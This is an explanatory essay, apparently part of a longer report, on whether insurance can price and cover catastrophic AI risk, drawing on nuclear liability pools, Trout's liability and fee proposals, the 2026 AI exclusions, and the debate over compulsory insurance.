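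The insurer's need to hold capital makes it even harder to estimate the risk from the price. An insurer that can't spread this risk across similar ones may have to keep the whole $1 billion available. Suppose its investors want 8% a year for leaving that money at risk, which adds $80 million to the price. The price is then $80.1 million if the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and $90 million if it is 1 in 100, so a hundredfold difference in risk changes the price by about 12%.

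### Pricing events with almost no history

Past claims can be a poor guide even to a familiar hazard. Hurricane Andrew caused about $15 billion of insured losses in 1992 and bankrupted several insurers, which had based their prices on a few decades of milder storms. Insurers then adopted catastrophe models, which simulate tens of thousands of years of storms, estimate the damage to every insured building in each year and apply the policy terms. The average annual loss is the pure premium, and the losses in the worst years indicate how much capital the insurer needs.

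Hurricane models rely on measurements of wind and buildings. For a hazard without such measurements, underwriters ask engineers how a system could fail and estimate the probability of each step, much as the NRC does for nuclear near misses. Cristian Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects insurers to build such models for AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a group that includes insurers, brokers and AI researchers proposes using AI models' test scores to help set prices. The group notes that the length of the tasks AI agents can finish alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims would be a poor guide to this year's risk. Test scores are more current, but they don't measure how many people will try to misuse a model.

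Insurers also limit their losses from a bad guess by pooling, where many companies each take a small share of the same risk.

### The nuclear insurance pools

In the 1950s, American electricity companies would not build nuclear reactors without insurance, and insurers had no past claims to go by. Insurers formed pools that offered up to $60 million of liability cover for each reactor, an unprecedented amount for a single site. A 1957 government study estimated that a worst-case accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, more than 100 times the cover the pools had offered.

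Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year. It required operators of large reactors to buy the private cover, added $500 million of government money and capped liability for any one accident at the total of $560 million. In 1966 Congress made operators waive most of their legal defences after a serious enough accident, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power*.

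Starting in 1975, Congress replaced the government's money with a promise by every reactor operator to contribute after an accident at any reactor. Private insurance now covers the first $500 million, and operators would then owe up to about $166 million for each reactor they run, for a total of about $16 billion. Friedman's plan to make AI developers cover one another's unpaid damages works similarly. The European scheme described in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) is smaller and still uses public money. It provides at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from a group of states.

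American nuclear insurance worked as intended after the Three Mile Island accident. The insurance pools began paying evacuated families' living costs within days and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. A liability cap helps victims get paid quickly, but, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out, it does not limit the harm an accident can do.

Insurers also inspect the plants. American Nuclear Insurers, the liability pool, sends specialist engineers, shares their recommendations with the operators and sets a separate price for each site. Trout thinks it can do this because it has a monopoly, so an operator who resents an inspection can't switch to a more relaxed insurer. Operators insure their own property through a mutual, an insurer they jointly own. The mutual requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after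 Three Mile Island to inspect plants and spread good practice.

The institute's power became clear at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the NRC shut down in 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute told the owner's board and the NRC about warnings that managers had ignored, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

It is hard to tell how much safer the insurers made nuclear power. They had been inspecting reactors for two decades before Three Mile Island and did not prevent it. Plants improved afterwards, under both stricter NRC rules and the institute's inspections. The public learned little from either body. A project of Public Citizen asked to see reports on safety problems that the institute had given the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them.

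Trout notes that the government calculated the fee for its own share of the cover from a plant's maximum power output. The fee was therefore no guide to the risk, and a careless operator paid the same as a careful one. At $30 a year per megawatt of heat, a 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000 for $500 million of cover. An outsider who took this for a pure premium would infer about a one-in-5,600 chance of a full payout each year, but nobody had estimated that chance.

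### Trout's two proposals for AI

For AI disasters that insurers could cover, Trout wants to copy the liability rules for nuclear accidents. Victims would not have to prove that a developer was careless, and they could sue only the developer, not the companies that used its model. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to carry insurance up to that cap. These rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", which either cause catastrophic losses or easily could have.

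That definition would cover some near misses, but someone would have to decide which. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident. The NRC decided that even Three Mile Island, the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power, was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so the operator kept its legal defences.

Trout doubts that a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful. The hypothetical developer with $200 billion in assets and a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe already expects to pay $200 million a year. Insurance up to a $200 billion cap would have the same pure premium, so it would give the firm no new reason to take care. If a developer worth $20 billion created the same danger, insurance would raise its expected yearly cost from $20 million to $200 million. Compulsory insurance would therefore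 do most to correct the judgment-proof problem among smaller developers.

Trout proposes making the state the insurer of last resort for losses too large for any insurer to cover. Each developer would pay a fee for every large training run, based on the run's expected harm. If the invented developer did one such run a year, it would owe $10 billion a year. A $1 billion precaution that halved the risk would then be worth taking, because it would halve the fee.

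The estimate of the risk would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own. Trout would pay them by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks each expert for an answer and for a prediction of how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = log(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose the group predicted that 15% of the experts would put the risk above 1%, and 30% did. Those experts each score log(30/15), or about 0.69. The other 70%, compared with a predicted 85%, each score log(70/85), or about −0.19. An expert does best by answering honestly, provided that most of the others do too. Because developers would gain from understating the danger, Trout suggests leaving out a company's answers when setting that company's fee.

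The method rewards experts for sincere answers but can't check whether those answers are accurate, because there have been no catastrophes to compare them with. Trout's sample question asks only how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Unless the survey also asked about each company's safeguards, the new fee would have the same flaw as the nuclear one, with computing power in place of megawatts. The new fee would still have one advantage over private insurance, because the government could publish the experts' estimate every year.

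Trout would spend the fees on safety research, and public money would favour projects that several developers support. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the matching formula would bring its total to $16 million, whereas a project with one $4 million donor would get no match.

### Exclusions and self-insurance in 2026

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to prepare for a public share offering. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. An executive at the insurer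 Liberty called the filing "a signal", as Sellers (2026) reported. The threat of shareholder suits gives the company's lawyers a strong reason to list every risk, which weakens the warning as evidence.

The amounts of cover insurers have offered are more informative. Dey (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophe in the state laws. The head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon said insurers lacked the capacity model developers need.

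OpenAI has considered insuring itself, either by setting aside some of its roughly $60 billion from investors (The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*) or by creating a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. Anthropic had to pay part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with its own money, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

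Most other companies that use AI rely on policies that don't mention AI, an arrangement insurers call silent cover. The dangers of silent cover became clear in 2017, when malicious software called NotPetya shut down computers around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that said little about cyberattacks. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, and the dispute lasted until they settled in 2024.

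To avoid a repeat, insurers have started to exclude AI by name. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators to approve exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its own. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026. By autumn such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*). Most insurers, however, still had not said whether they covered AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

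Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, interviewed Erin Kenneally, who said that insurers were writing AI out of policies faster than they were writing it in. Kenneally's company sells data to underwriters, so she benefits if insurers think they need more data, but her account fits the other accounts. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects a wave of disputes over the new wording. If a company used AI to draft an advertisement and a rival sues over it, a court may have to decide whether the claim arose from AI.

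Some insurers sell specialist AI cover, but the market is small and aimed at companies that use AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and the Canadian firm Armilla began selling AI liability cover backed by Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025. Trout and colleagues think total cover for a large business could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry shares data and standards. They don't expect this cover to extend to weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, which they think would need a mutual insurer for frontier developers, government support or catastrophe bonds. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose their money if the disaster happens. Because investors trade these bonds, the prices could give outsiders a running estimate of the risk, which private policies don't provide.

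### What a refusal can mean

An insurer that turns down an AI developer may have any of several reasons, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

| Reason for refusing | Past example | Is the danger likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Claims are frequent | Life insurers and asbestos workers, 1918 | Yes |
| Nobody can estimate the chance | Cover above $60 million for the first reactors | Unknown |
| Many customers would claim at once | Terrorism after 11 September 2001 | Perhaps not |

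EconoFact says insurers are reluctant to cover AI because they lack reliable data and fear very large losses, which are the reasons in the lower two rows. Trout and colleagues stress that many losses could happen at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 businesses $1 million of cover each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying more than $25 million. If all the businesses use the same AI model and a single fault would hit them all, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. An insurer could sensibly accept the first group and refuse the second, even though the danger to each customer is the same.

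Refusing to insure a risk can also cause harm. After the September 11 attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and building projects stalled until Congress agreed in 2002 to pay most of the losses from a future attack. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers reacted by withdrawing cover.

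Insurance prices would be a poor guide to the largest risks even if insurers did sell the cover. An insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, so a developer with $300 million of cover would cost it the same whether the damage came to $1 billion or $10 trillion. The premium would therefore not show whether a model could cause a bad accident or end civilisation. Insurers could not solve this by raising the limit, because all the property and liability insurers in the United States together have only about $1 trillion beyond what they expect to owe.

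Outsiders rarely see an individual developer's insurance documents. US insurers file standard policy wording with state regulators, which is how the press learned of the exclusions, but a developer's premium and its answers to underwriters stay private. In a federal lawsuit, the defendant must show the plaintiff any policy that might pay the damages. The underwriter's file is much harder to get, though it may contain the company's own description of its risks. That description would be useful to a plaintiff because the company had a reason to be accurate, since an insurer can cancel the cover of a customer who misled it.

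### Should insurance be compulsory?

Weil argues for compulsory insurance because it would require a more cautious party to approve each release. Trout adds that the companies that succeed in a race are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, a form of the winner's curse. With compulsory insurance, they would have to pay a premium for that danger every year, however optimistic their managers were. If no insurer would cover a company, it could not operate.

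Opponents would call that a ban decided by underwriters who admit they can't estimate the risk. The richest developers could best afford the premiums, so the rule might also drive out their smaller competitors. Gregory Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build an AI insurance market for the opposite purpose, to speed up the use of AI.

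As Shavell warned, insurance can make a company less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter it with inspections and lower premiums for safer customers, but they don't always try hard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviews cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. After a data breach, for example, a company's lawyers often hire the investigators so that they can claim privilege over the findings, as the cigarette companies did with their research. Compulsory insurance that worked this way could leave the public with less evidence than before.

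Trout concludes that requiring insurance for everyday AI losses would do little good, because customers already punish companies whose products fail them. Trout would limit the requirement to catastrophes and bar developers from meeting it through a captive insurer, since a company that insures itself gets no outside scrutiny. The preferred arrangement is one specialist insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in such laws, though the company did not fund the research.

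Like Friedman's plan, a mutual insurer would give each developer a reason to watch the others. It would also require rivals to share safety information and perhaps refuse to insure a competitor's next model. Subscribers are already suing four developers over an alleged agreement to slow AI down, so developers would probably want an exemption from competition law before joining.
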